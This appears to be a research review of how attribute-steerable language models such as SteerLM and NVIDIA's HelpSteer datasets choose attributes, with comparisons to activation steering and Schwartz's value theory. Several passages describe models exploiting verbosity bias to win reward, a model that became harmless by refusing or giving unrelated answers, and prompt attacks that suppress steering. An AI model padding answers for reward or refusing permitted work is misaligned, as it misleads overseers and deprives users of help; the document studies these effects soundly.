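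The measures may explain some of the pattern. Perplexity tends to fall with length, because a longer text gives the scoring model more context for predicting the next word. Wang and colleagues also trained a version without the Open Assistant attributes, and its answers were as long as those of the version without verbosity, at about 1,022 characters. Its perplexity was 3.24, compared with 3.72 for the version without verbosity and 2.88 for the full model. On this rough comparison, shorter answers could account for a little under half of the rise in perplexity when verbosity is removed. They can't directly explain the TruthfulQA result, because the model doesn't write answers in that test, which measures how much probability it gives to true answers from a list.

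Chance may explain much of the rest. Each row appears to come from a single training run, and two runs on the same data can score differently because of random choices such as the order of the examples. Wang and colleagues don't report how large such differences are. The TruthfulQA score is 0.014 higher without helpfulness, which they interpret as a sign that correctness can improve when training doesn't also target helpfulness. But the score is lower by the same amount without correctness, so if that loss could be noise, the gain could be too.

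The MT Bench column gives another reason to suspect noise. Removing the five attributes one at a time lowers the score by a total of 2.29 points, but removing all five together lowers it by only 0.64. Overlapping labels should produce the opposite pattern. When only helpfulness is removed, the closely related correctness label can partly replace it, so single removals should lower the score a little and the joint removal should lower it a lot. But if the full model's score of 7.54 was partly luck, every other row would look like a loss. Similarly, removing verbosity alone lowers the TruthfulQA score more than removing all five attributes.

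Training several models for each row with different random seeds would show which differences are real. But the experiment would still measure what a label contributes during training, which is slightly different from what happens when a user keeps all the labels and changes the value of one.

### Length and perceived helpfulness

Verbosity bias, a judge's mistake of giving credit for length itself, makes it particularly hard to separate length from helpfulness. Part of the connection between them is legitimate, since a longer answer often contains more relevant information, as Wang and colleagues suggest. A helpfulness rating can reflect both the added information and the bias, without showing how much of each.

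Training on a single reward can increase unintended changes in other attributes, such as length. Abadal Lloret and colleagues compared models that summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model learned from human preferences. A model trained with PPO wrote summaries 2.2 times as long as the SFT model's, even though people were supposed to value conciseness. The researchers' method, which labels responses with words from "Horrible" to "Excellent", produced summaries about a third shorter than PPO's. GPT-4 preferred each model's summaries about equally often, so much of the extra length from PPO seems to have been unnecessary.

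Suppose raters add half a point to the helpfulness of every long answer, so that a short answer deserving a 3 and a long answer deserving a 2.5 both receive a 3. A model trained to maximize the helpfulness rating can then gain half a point by padding its answers. SteerLM reduces this incentive by labeling verbosity separately, which lets a user request helpfulness 3 with verbosity 0. For that setting, the model has learned from short answers that deserve their 3.

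Raising verbosity to 4 while keeping helpfulness at 3 produces long answers that deserve only 2.5 for helpfulness, because the raters overrated long answers. Separate ratings let users avoid unnecessary length, but they don't correct this bias. The developer would have to adjust the helpfulness ratings for length or get raters to ignore length.

The removal experiment is weak evidence that the helpfulness label still affects length. Removing the helpfulness label shortened answers by 107 characters, while removing the verbosity label shortened them by 171. A better test would lower the verbosity setting and measure helpfulness directly. MT Bench isn't ideal for this because its judge, GPT-4, tends to prefer longer answers, so a lower score might mean that the answers were worse or only that they were shorter.

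Training data can also tie length to unrelated attributes. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer questions while working a given theme into each answer. The themed answers had a median length of 1,167 characters, compared with 338 for ordinary answers to the same questions. A model trained on both could learn to write a long answer whenever it sees any theme label.

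### Harmless but less helpful

Abadal Lloret and colleagues found a clearer side effect when they adapted SteerLM for conversations from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo label each response "Harmless and very helpful", "Harmless and helpful", "Harmless and not helpful", or "Harmful". They trained a model on these phrases for their own method but converted them to numbers for the SteerLM version, so "Harmless and very helpful" became "harmful:0,helpful:2".

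After 20 rounds of training, the researchers' own method had increased the number of harmless and very helpful responses by 49% and halved the number of harmful ones. The SteerLM version, which was trained to be both harmless and very helpful, also produced fewer harmful responses, but it did not increase the share in either of the two helpful categories. The researchers conclude that it became less harmful by becoming less helpful, for instance by refusing to answer a question or giving an unrelated answer.

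This isn't a direct test of the original SteerLM, because the adaptation differs in several ways.

| | Original SteerLM | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | From a predictor trained on human ratings | From GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Attributes | Seven, each from 0 to 9 | Harmfulness and helpfulness, in four fixed combinations |
| Responses used for training | Mostly existing conversations, then one round of new responses | The model's own responses, over 20 rounds |
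| Values requested for new responses | Many combinations with quality at 9 | The best category |
| Model size | 43 or 13 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |

The four categories could have caused some of the trouble. They put every harmful response in one group, whether it was useless or gave the user exactly what they asked for. The model therefore had no examples showing how helpfulness varies among harmful responses.

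Drift from the starting model is a less likely explanation. Like the original SteerLM, the dialogue models had no penalty for drifting, but Abadal Lloret and colleagues say the models didn't drift too far without one.

The comparison suggests that the form of a label matters. Both versions used the same categories from the same rater, but only the one with word labels learned to distinguish "very helpful" from "helpful". A model learns something about what "very helpful" means during pretraining, but it has to learn the meaning of "helpful:2" from the examples. The label's form may matter less for larger models or with more training data. The same rater also judged the results, so human judges might have seen a smaller difference.

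### Steering several attributes at once

*ORBIT* changes a model's internal state while the model writes, instead of training it on labels. It finds a direction for each attribute by comparing the internal states produced by contrasting prompts, such as concise and wordy ones. Moving the state along that direction should strengthen the attribute.

Side effects may occur because the directions for different attributes are not perpendicular. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the directions for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Moving the model's internal state one unit towards "concise" therefore moves it 0.45 units away from "expert". The directions for casual and empathetic tones had a similarity of 0.46, so strengthening one would tend to strengthen the other.

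Adding the directions for several attributes together can cancel one attribute or exaggerate another. *ORBIT* finds the space that contains all the chosen directions, then rotates the state within that space towards a combined target. The rotation doesn't change the state's overall size or the part of the state outside that space. The method acts only at tokens where the state points away from at least one requested attribute.

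The researchers used HelpSteer to test three changes at once: more helpfulness, more coherence and less verbosity. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered 500 prompts, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 0 to 4 using HelpSteer's descriptions of each level. Two other steering methods, MSRS and MAT-STEER, learn from HelpSteer's human ratings.

| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity (lower is better) |
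|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| MAT-STEER | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| *ORBIT* | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

*ORBIT* reduced the verbosity of answers by only 0.2 points out of 4, with no measured loss of helpfulness or coherence. Helpfulness barely changed, but it had little room to improve because it started near the top of the scale. The other two methods made the answers less helpful and less coherent, and MAT-STEER also made them wordier, even though it was supposed to reduce verbosity.

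All three attributes changed together in this test, so it can't show what happens when a user changes only verbosity. GPT-4o also didn't rate correctness or complexity, though a shorter answer could easily leave out a necessary fact or use simpler language. The comparison doesn't include SteerLM, so we can't tell whether training on labels would have made the attributes more independent.

Other experiments in the paper show that steering gets harder when more attributes are steered at once. On prompts that test conversational tone, *ORBIT* improved 97% of the requested tones when it steered one at a time, 55% with two and 48% with three. In another test, it raised the score for a casual tone from 1.5 to 8.2 out of 10 while lowering the score for an expert tone from 7.3 to 1.4. This was a much larger change than in the HelpSteer test, but coherence fell from 95 to 84 out of 100.

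### A SteerLM-style model with concept labels

Castillo and colleagues included a SteerLM-style model among the baselines for their system. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the themed answers described above. Each prompt contained up to four short labels, each with a level from 0 to 10. The labels named concepts, such as a topic or a kind of text, so the results are more about the format of SteerLM's settings than about attributes like correctness.

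A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2, separately for whether the requested concept was present, whether the answer followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The last column gives the share of the concept score that remained after an attack, in which another language model wrote text to add to the prompt to suppress the concept.

| Method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Concept score kept after attack |
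|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, SteerLM-style labels | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 | 73% |
| Pythia, written instruction with similar training | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 | 85% |
| Pythia, written instruction without this training | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 | 76% |
| Castillo and colleagues' model, separate control input | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 | 92% |

Without steering, Pythia's concept score was 0.28, so the labels had a large effect. Their side effects look small. Castillo and colleagues' quality score, which combines instruction-following and fluency, was 1.44 without steering and 1.34 with the labels. Adding a concept's direction to Pythia's internal state gave a similar concept score of 1.11, but fluency fell to 0.03.

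Written instructions worked better than labels after training on the same themed answers. That may be because the instruction described the exact concept, while the labels were the four closest matches from a fixed list of 844, so the result doesn't show that words work better than numbers. Castillo and colleagues also calculated each label's level from how closely the label matched the concept and never varied the level independently, so we don't know whether a label at 8 would have produced more of the concept than the same label at 4.

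The attack shows that an attribute can change even when its setting doesn't. The labels stayed in the prompt, but the added text removed about a quarter of their effect. In a stronger attack, the researchers used the model's internals to optimize the added input, and both trained Pythia models kept only 33% to 42% of their concept scores. An ordinary prompt may also conflict with a setting, such as when a user writes "be brief" while verbosity is set to 4.

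The figures for side effects are less reliable than those for the intended effect. When people rated 150 of the answers, their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.62 for the concept, but only 0.43 for fluency and 0.30 for following the instruction. In 73 of the 150, the judge gave a 1 for fluency and the person gave a 2. Because the judge differs from people this often, the fall in quality from 1.44 to 1.34 could be a real effect of the labels or too small for a reader to notice.

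## Why do developers choose practical attributes?

HelpSteer's attributes came from faults that Wang and colleagues found in an earlier model. They had trained SteerLM on the Open Assistant ratings, and most of the model's responses were helpful, but some were factually wrong, incoherent, too simple or too wordy. These faults match the four attributes they added to overall helpfulness: correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A team that starts with what is wrong with a model's answers will naturally choose properties of answers, which largely explains why the list looks so practical.

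### The stated reasons for HelpSteer

Wang and colleagues also wanted, more generally, to clarify what makes a response helpful. They argue that researchers had defined safety in detail but the criteria for helpfulness were still unclear, and that many developers had stopped trying to define them and trained on whichever answer people preferred. They hoped that rating verbosity separately would keep models from learning to add length instead of substance.

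HelpSteer's developers had also noticed weak results on rewriting, summarizing, classifying, extracting information, and answering questions from a supplied text. Prompts for these tasks usually include a long passage, and the developers suspect that Open Assistant's volunteers found such prompts unappealing. HelpSteer therefore includes many of these tasks, and its average prompt has about 2,500 characters, compared with about 400 in Open Assistant.

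The choice of prompts probably made the chosen attributes look more important. When someone asks a model to extract the dates from a contract, almost everything depends on whether the dates are right and complete, and humor contributes nothing. A dataset full of requests for advice about a family quarrel might have made tact look essential and complexity look minor. (This is an inference. Wang and colleagues don't discuss how the mix of prompts affects which attributes matter.)

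The attributes also draw on earlier research on particular tasks. Wang and colleagues cite Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who judged summaries by accuracy, coverage and coherence, and Wu and colleagues (2023), who emphasized relevance, factuality and completeness in long answers. HelpSteer's correctness attribute combines several of these criteria.

Wang and colleagues justify complexity and verbosity by why people approve of a response. They write that complexity matters because "people tend to trust experts more", and that verbosity matters because earlier studies found that people tend to prefer longer answers, possibly for the extra information. But people can also approve of a response that sounds expert and is wrong. When the researchers removed the correctness label, the model's answers reached a higher reading grade, and the researchers warn that training could produce complex-sounding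 answers with little basis in fact.

### What the cost argument explains

Ratings are supposed to be cheaper than comparisons. Dong and colleagues estimate that new data for SteerLM would cost about a tenth as much to collect as new data for RLHF. With four to nine responses per prompt, they count 6 to 36 comparisons for RLHF and four to nine ratings for SteerLM, so RLHF needs 1.5 to 4 times as many judgments. They also say that RLHF developers keep collecting comparisons as the model improves, while SteerLM needs only one round of ratings, which must account for the rest of the tenfold saving.

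This estimate overstates the advantage of ratings. A rater can rank nine responses, and so order all 36 pairs, without making 36 separate judgments. Each HelpSteer rating also consists of five scores, so four responses require 20 scores, compared with six comparisons. HelpSteer2 has only two responses per prompt, so each rater gives ten scores where a single comparison would do. It was also a second round of data collection, with responses from newer models. The argument that ratings take less work was therefore much weaker by 2024, but NVIDIA still collected attribute ratings for HelpSteer2.

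Even if the estimate were right, it would explain only why developers rate responses instead of comparing them. Scoring 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 would take as many scores for fairness as for verbosity. Cost is a reason to keep the list short, since each new attribute adds a judgment to every response. It is also a reason to choose attributes that people can judge quickly. A rater can see immediately that an answer is long, but may have to think longer about whether it treats both sides of a dispute fairly.

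Developers can't have chosen attributes only because they are easy to rate, though. Raters agreed rather poorly on coherence and complexity in HelpSteer2, but both attributes stayed in the dataset.

### Labels that should always be off

Dong and colleagues left out six of Open Assistant's 13 labels. They say they excluded three of these, the labels for hate speech, personal information and replies in the wrong language, because a developer would always want them off.

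This rule is sensible for choosing settings but less convincing for choosing training labels, because it would also exclude quality. Nobody wants low quality either, yet Dong and colleagues credit the quality label in particular with most of the improvement over plain SFT. The label helped because it let the model learn from poor responses without imitating them.

A hate speech label could work the same way. Suppose the training data contain a fluent, detailed answer that insults an ethnic group. With the label, the model can learn to associate the insult with "hate speech: 9" and avoid it when the setting is 0. Without it, only the remaining labels can mark the answer as bad. The toxicity and inappropriateness labels would probably do so in most cases, so the omission may have done little harm. But NVIDIA's later Nemotron model included hate speech in its default string, set to 0, which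 makes sense if a label can be useful even when nobody will ever set it above 0.

Dong and colleagues say they kept toxicity and violence adjustable for use in game characters and in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful output to find weaknesses. They acknowledge that malicious users could abuse these settings, and suggest giving users only some of the attributes unless they can show an acceptable reason for having the others.

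In their ethics statement, Dong and colleagues say that giving developers explicit control over a model's value system is better than dictating one they can't adjust. The developer then decides which parts of that system a user can change, which gives developers more control than the word "user-steerable" in the paper's title implies.

### Ratings that already existed

The other methods depended even more on what was available. The table separates the reasons that the researchers give from reasons that seem likely.

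| Method or dataset | Attributes | Source of the scores | Stated reason | Likely further reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | Seven Open Assistant labels | Volunteers | Relevance to human preferences | The labels already existed |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Raters hired for the project | Faults in earlier responses; length mistaken for quality | Fit with office-style tasks |
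| Rewards-in-Context | Mainly harmlessness, helpfulness and humor | Public reward models | Preferences have many dimensions and can conflict | The reward models already existed |
| Directional Preference Alignment | Helpfulness and verbosity | UltraFeedback and HelpSteer | Models exploit verbosity bias | HelpSteer had verbosity ratings |

Yang and colleagues describe their reward models as "off-the-shelf". Rewards-in-Context can use almost any reward model, and adding another requires little beyond a slightly longer prompt, so the researchers did not need to decide which attributes matter. In their experiments with summaries, one reward measures faithfulness to the original post, but the other two, "pref1" and "pref2", are scores from two models of what people prefer. Neither label names a property, so a user who raised "pref1" would not know what kind of summary to expect.

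Wang, Lin and colleagues had a more specific reason for choosing verbosity. They cite a study that found 77% of ChatGPT's answers verbose, and another in which answers grew to 2.5 times their original length over repeated rounds of DPO. HelpSteer has the verbosity ratings needed to train a reward model on this attribute, but UltraFeedback, the dataset they used for fine-tuning, does not. That is probably why they trained the reward model on both.

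Commercial restrictions further limited the choice of data. UltraFeedback has GPT-4's scores for honesty and truthfulness, but Wang and colleagues were wary of GPT-4's ratings, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models. They considered training on such data "potentially litigious". NVIDIA sells tools to other companies, so a dataset that its customers couldn't safely use would have had limited value. *HelpSteer3-Preference* still compares datasets partly on whether they permit commercial use.

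Once a company releases ratings under an open license, other researchers have a good reason to use the same attributes. *ORBIT*, the steering method from 2026, used three of HelpSteer's five. An attribute may therefore be popular in research papers more because one team chose it in 2023 and the license was convenient than because many researchers independently judged it important.

### Are these the right attributes?

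NVIDIA must have had reasons besides convenience for choosing HelpSteer's attributes, because it paid for new ratings when it could have kept using Open Assistant's. Wang and colleagues call the attributes a "foundational framework" for making models more helpful. Two results appear to support this claim, in addition to the regression on helpfulness ratings, which correlated closely with correctness anyway.

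Retraining without labels for any of the five HelpSteer attributes lowered the MT Bench score by 0.64 points, while retraining without those for the Open Assistant attributes (quality, humor, toxicity and creativity) lowered it by only 0.18. Wang and colleagues conclude that HelpSteer's attributes contribute more to helpfulness.

That conclusion is fair for MT Bench, but the test was very unlikely to favor the Open Assistant attributes. The researchers set humor, toxicity and creativity to 0 when they used the model, and MT Bench scores answers to mostly serious questions on how useful they are. The quality label also couldn't add much alongside the helpfulness label, because the two measure nearly the same thing. The experiment supports HelpSteer's attributes for their intended purpose.

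People's explanations of their preferences provide the other result. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, researchers had a language model check whether each explanation discussed each attribute:

| Attribute | Share of explanations that discuss it |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 8.0% |

They also checked the explanations for 24 factors from earlier research, and about 90% mentioned at least one of the 11 that are close to HelpSteer's attributes, such as relevance or conciseness.

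This support is weaker than it looks, because the raters had scored both responses on the five attributes before choosing between them and had been given guidelines on which characteristics to prioritize. Naturally, they mentioned the criteria they had just used. Raters who had received no list would have provided better evidence. Even with the list, they rarely mentioned complexity.

A more basic difficulty is that a good component of helpfulness may make a poor setting. Wang and colleagues argue that creativity and humor aren't essential, because in Open Assistant they correlate only weakly, or even slightly negatively, with quality. But the average correlation would also be weak if people disagreed about whether they liked these attributes. Suppose half of a model's users would rate a funny answer one point higher than a plain one, and the other half one point lower. The average effect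 of humor would be zero, even though every user cares about it and a humor setting would give all of them better answers.

Nearly everyone wants correct answers, so correctness correlates closely with helpfulness but is of little use as a setting. Wang and colleagues used complexity and verbosity, the two attributes with the weakest connection to helpfulness, to demonstrate that users could steer their model.

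The correlations are a reasonable argument for leaving humor out of a definition of helpfulness, but not out of a list of settings. They don't prove that people disagree about humor either, since a weak correlation could mean that most people don't care. To find good settings, a developer would have to measure how much preferences for an attribute differ between users and between tasks. HelpSteer had one rating per response, so it could not provide this measurement.

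HelpSteer is also limited by its raters, who all lived in the United States. Wang and colleagues say that ideas of helpfulness may differ between cultures, and suggest that others could use their method to collect ratings elsewhere. Those ratings would show whether people in another country find the same answers less helpful or more wordy, but they would not easily reveal a missing attribute. If readers somewhere cared a great deal about formal address, for example, raters could only express this by lowering the helpfulness score, and people analyzing the scores would not know the reason.

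### Settings in commercial products

Unlike the HelpSteer team, companies that sell access to a model need settings that customers will use. OpenAI's verbosity parameter is practical because it affects cost and speed as well as style. Developers usually pay by the token and wait longer for longer answers.

ChatGPT's settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji have little in common with HelpSteer's attributes and are closer to the creativity and humor labels that Wang and colleagues decided not to collect. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, only 1.4% of raters' explanations mentioned how friendly a response was and 0.5% mentioned empathy, so a developer who chose settings based on what raters mention would not have offered warmth.

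The guidelines had asked those raters to concentrate on substance, so the fact that they did not mention tone is weak evidence about what users enjoy. People who use the same assistant every day may care about its tone even if people paid to compare two answers do not. Users may also differ more about tone than about correctness, which would make warmth a good setting but a poor measure of quality.

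Risk probably matters too. An answer with too many emoji is a nuisance at worst, so a company can offer an emoji setting to everyone. SteerLM's toxicity setting would be much harder to offer in a mass-market product, even with the restrictions Dong and colleagues propose. These explanations are inferences from the settings, and a company may have commercial reasons it doesn't publish.

### From attribute ratings to overall preferences

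NVIDIA's datasets later moved back towards the overall preferences that HelpSteer had criticized, at first by adding them to the attribute ratings. Raters for HelpSteer2 scored each response on the five attributes, then compared the two responses on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". NVIDIA first published only the attribute ratings because, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the team lacked the resources for experiments to show that the preferences were valuable.

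The researchers wanted to compare training a reward model to predict ratings with training it on choices. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The overall score is the average accuracy across four categories.

| Training data for the reward model | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| All five attribute ratings | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% |
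| Preferences only, best version | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences | 93.7% |

A reward model trained on helpfulness alone did slightly better on RewardBench than one trained on all five attributes, though the five-attribute model did better on the difficult chat prompts (85.5% compared with 84.2%). *HelpSteer2-Preference* gives two practical advantages of using one attribute: the objectives can't conflict, and nobody has to choose weights for combining five scores. However, RewardBench only tests whether a model can identify the better response overall. It doesn't test whether the model can identify the wordier or simpler one, as a user's settings require.

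Two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness while one is still a little better, and preferences capture that difference. When two responses had equal helpfulness scores, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This helps explain why combining ratings and preferences worked best. A further adjustment raised the combination's accuracy to 94.1%.

The researchers still recommend attribute ratings for filtering training data, but they recommend preferences for RLHF. A predicted helpfulness of 4 means that a response is perfectly helpful, and the scores for other attributes describe it further. The scores from their best preference-based model ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7 and were meaningful only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt.

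*HelpSteer3-Preference* contains 40,476 samples with overall preferences and short justifications. Its description of the data collection includes no attribute ratings, and the paper gives no reason for doing without them. Its stated aims are better quality, harder tasks and more languages. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, including professional programmers and raters with science degrees.

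The earlier results suggest one reason. If the goal is a single reward for RLHF, five extra scores per response are expensive and may not improve accuracy. The wider range of tasks suggests another. Programmers had to check whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, while raters in the multilingual part had to penalize answers in the wrong language. Five fixed scales would fit such different tasks badly. (A reply in the wrong language is also one of the faults that Dong and colleagues had dropped from their labels.)

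Raters still weighed several attributes after the scores were dropped. The guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* said they should prioritize instruction-following, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order, and penalize unnecessary length. If two responses were otherwise tied, they should prefer the shorter one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* built on these guidelines. The developer had fixed the order of priority, and the published preference recorded only the result, so a user who cares more about formatting than correctness, or who likes long answers, has no setting to adjust.

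Length also became a concern again. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used its best reward model to train Llama 3.1 70B with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, and the average answer grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. The score on a length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval also rose, from 38.1 to 57.6, so the researchers believe the extra text was meaningful. They may be right, although a language model judged the test.

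The reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* provide clearer evidence of a bias toward longer answers. The model trained on the English data preferred a short, good answer to a short, flawed one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the flawed answer was longer. For a model trained on the multilingual data, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Overall preferences can therefore teach a reward model to favor length even when the guidelines penalize it, though the strength of the bias depends on the data. The experiment didn't include a reward model trained on separate verbosity ratings, so we can't tell whether HelpSteer's original approach would have prevented the problem.

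### Did the researchers consider psychological values?

Neither Dong and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues mention a psychological theory of values, so any explanation of why they didn't use one has to be an inference.

The researchers knew some relevant psychology. Dong and colleagues mention earlier chatbots that followed emotions such as "Angry" and "Joyful" or styles such as "Curious" and "Sympathetic". To support the claim that human preferences have many dimensions, they cite a review of neuroaesthetics, the study of how the brain responds to art, and a paper on fairness in machine learning. Wang, Lin and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky when they argue that a diverse population's preferences may not fit a single ranking.

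*HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest. It cites two studies, from 1985 and 2000, on measuring people's values in surveys, but it draws on them only for the question of format, not for the values themselves. Researchers had long debated whether people should rate each value separately or rank the values against each other, and NVIDIA's team faced the same choice with responses. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the 1985 study found that ratings and rankings capture different but complementary information, and the 2000 study found that forced choices distinguish more clearly between values.

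One likely reason is that the researchers needed labels for texts, whereas a value theory describes people. A rater can check whether a two-sentence summary about blue light is accurate, complete and short. The same rater would struggle to rate how much it expresses a concern for tradition or security, and most summaries would probably get the same score. The benchmarks also favored practical attributes, since MT Bench and RewardBench give higher scores to answers that are correct and follow instructions. A team that wanted a higher score had little reason to look for anything else.

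## What would a psychological value theory offer instead?

Suppose someone asks a language model whether to leave a secure job in their home town for a riskier one abroad. One answer recommends staying, mainly because of the steady income and the person's aging parents, while another recommends going, mainly for the independence and new experience. Both could deserve a 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and a 2 for complexity and verbosity, so HelpSteer settings couldn't specify which one the model should write. The answers differ in which values take priority, and psychologists have theories about how people's values differ.

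### Schwartz's circle of values

The theory that AI researchers use most often comes from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. A liking for short emails wouldn't count, because it applies only to emails. Schwartz derives ten values from what individuals need, what getting along with others requires and what groups need to survive. Conformity, for example, is on the list because groups hold together only if members restrain impulses that would hurt others.

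| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | A safe and stable society, relationships and self |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or violating social expectations |
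| Tradition | Commitment to the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature |

The ten values form a circle, so universalism, at the bottom of the table, is next to self-direction, at the top. Values close together on the circle reflect similar motives. Seeking power and seeking achievement both serve a person's own interests, and success at one often helps with the other. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict because the actions people take to pursue one hinder the other. Someone who puts all their effort into their own success has less time to help others, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Someone who seeks novelty is likely to undermine old customs, so stimulation conflicts with tradition.

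Schwartz summarizes the circle with two dimensions. Self-direction and stimulation (openness to change) oppose security, conformity and tradition (conservation). Power and achievement (self-enhancement) oppose universalism and benevolence (self-transcendence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Samples from 67 nations support this structure. People differ a great deal in how important they find each value, but the same values tend to conflict everywhere. When researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the survey lacked, none of the items required an eleventh value. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, a later paper by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

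Schwartz writes in the short article *Understanding values* (i2Insights, 2022) that people do pursue competing values, "but not in a single act". They do so at different times and in different settings. A language model can't easily do this within one answer, which is close to a single act. The advice about the job can mention both independence and aging parents, but it can't recommend both going and staying.

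Moral foundations theory is another candidate. Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed it to explain moral judgment, which they divide into concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It is narrower than Schwartz's theory, which also covers desires that aren't moral concerns, such as those for adventure and pleasure. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Value FULCRA*, preferred Schwartz's theory partly for this reason. A developer who wanted settings only for moral questions might prefer the narrower list.

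### A value profile as a list of settings

Psychologists measure these priorities with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. It describes a series of people and asks respondents how similar each one is to themselves, on a scale from 1 to 6. Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, give the average scores of one group of respondents to the European Social Survey. In SteerLM's format, the group's profile would be:

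self-direction:2.1,stimulation:3.4,hedonism:2.7,achievement:2.3,power:2.8,security:3.1,conformity:2.9,tradition:4.2,benevolence:2.1,universalism:2.7

This looks like a SteerLM string, but the numbers mean something different. In SteerLM, "Verbosity:4" is used to get an answer that a rater would give a 4 for verbosity. "Tradition:4.2" measures how important tradition is to these people, without specifying how much tradition should feature in any particular answer.

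The scores are also meaningful mainly relative to each other, because some people rate nearly everything as important. Researchers therefore subtract each respondent's average from that person's scores. The average here is 2.83, so tradition becomes +1.37 and benevolence −0.73. If the group had rated all ten values one point higher, these differences would be the same. In this respect, a value profile is more like the preference weights in Directional Preference Alignment than like SteerLM's target levels.

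### How a profile differs from the HelpSteer attributes

| | Schwartz profile | HelpSteer attributes |
|---|---|---|
| What people rate | Their own priorities | One response to one prompt |
| Whether raters agree | Moderately, when they label texts with values | Well on helpfulness and correctness, less well on the rest |
| Use for fixing code | Usually none | All five apply |
| Whether users can predict the effect | Depends on the question | Fairly easy for verbosity, harder for complexity |

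A user can show what they find important by filling in the questionnaire once, without anyone else's opinion. But to make a model follow that profile, a developer also needs to know which values the model's answers express, so someone still has to rate texts.

People find this hard. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 and three people with master's degrees in psychology label 200 model responses. GPT-4's labels from different prompts had a consistency of about 0.72 for the ten values and 0.65 for 58 more specific items, and the people were about as consistent or slightly less. Kang and colleagues asked graduate students which of two arguments better matched a given profile, and the students' agreement was 0.54 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. HelpSteer2's published kappas range from 0.43 to 0.79 after filtering, but these measures differ too much to compare closely.

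High accuracy on a single value can also be misleading. Yao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to predict the labels, and it was right 96.3% of the time for tradition and 94.4% for stimulation, but only 71.6% for security and 63.0% for benevolence. Stimulation rarely came up in these conversations, so a model could have scored well by always answering "no connection". Security and benevolence came up often, so the model had to distinguish between the labels.

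Language models disagree even more when they rate how strongly a text expresses a value. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rate 10,000 texts per value from −10 (strongly opposed) to 10 (strongly supportive). For 48% of the texts, at least one model gave a positive rating and another gave a negative one. The highest and lowest ratings of the same text were 7.1 points apart on average.

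The researchers got steadier results by asking models which of two texts expressed a value more strongly. They gave each text a hidden score θ and chose the scores that best explained the comparisons, using

P(A ranks above B) = exp(θ_A) / [exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B)]

A text with a score one point higher should therefore win about 73% of the time. Converting the scores to the same scale from −10 to 10 left an average gap of 2.8 points and reduced sign flips to 29%. This is a clear improvement, but models still disagree on the direction for more than a quarter of items, which makes a setting hard to trust. NVIDIA also moved from ratings to comparisons for its reward models.

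Fixing code or summarizing a paragraph about blue light gives raters few values to label. Correcting a sorting function, for example, doesn't make it more traditional or benevolent. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, account for this by leaving a model unsteered when no value is relevant. They also looked for value conflicts in 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They found conflicts in 25% of the requests for personal advice, so even when users ask for advice, there is often no conflict for a profile to help resolve.

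When a value does matter, its effects can be surprising. Schwartz describes a survey of more than 35,000 Europeans in which people who placed more value on tradition and conformity agreed less that gay people should be free to live as they wish. People who placed more value on universalism and hedonism agreed more. A user who loves family recipes and religious holidays might raise the tradition setting and then find that the model has become less supportive of a gay relative. This would happen only if the model had learned the same association, but it could have done so from its training text, which was written by people who have it.

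Schwartz's theory, though, makes some effects easier to predict. If raising stimulation changes other values, self-direction should tend to rise, while tradition and security should tend to fall. HelpSteer's developers had only correlations in their data to predict from, and these differed between datasets.

### Training a model towards a profile

*Value FULCRA* treats a profile as a target for the model's answers. Yao and colleagues took 2,500 questions that might provoke harmful answers, with two model responses to each. GPT-4 labeled every response five times, each with a different prompt, marking each value as supported (+1), opposed (−1) or not involved (0). Yao and colleagues used the majority label, and people corrected the result where the five labels differed too much.

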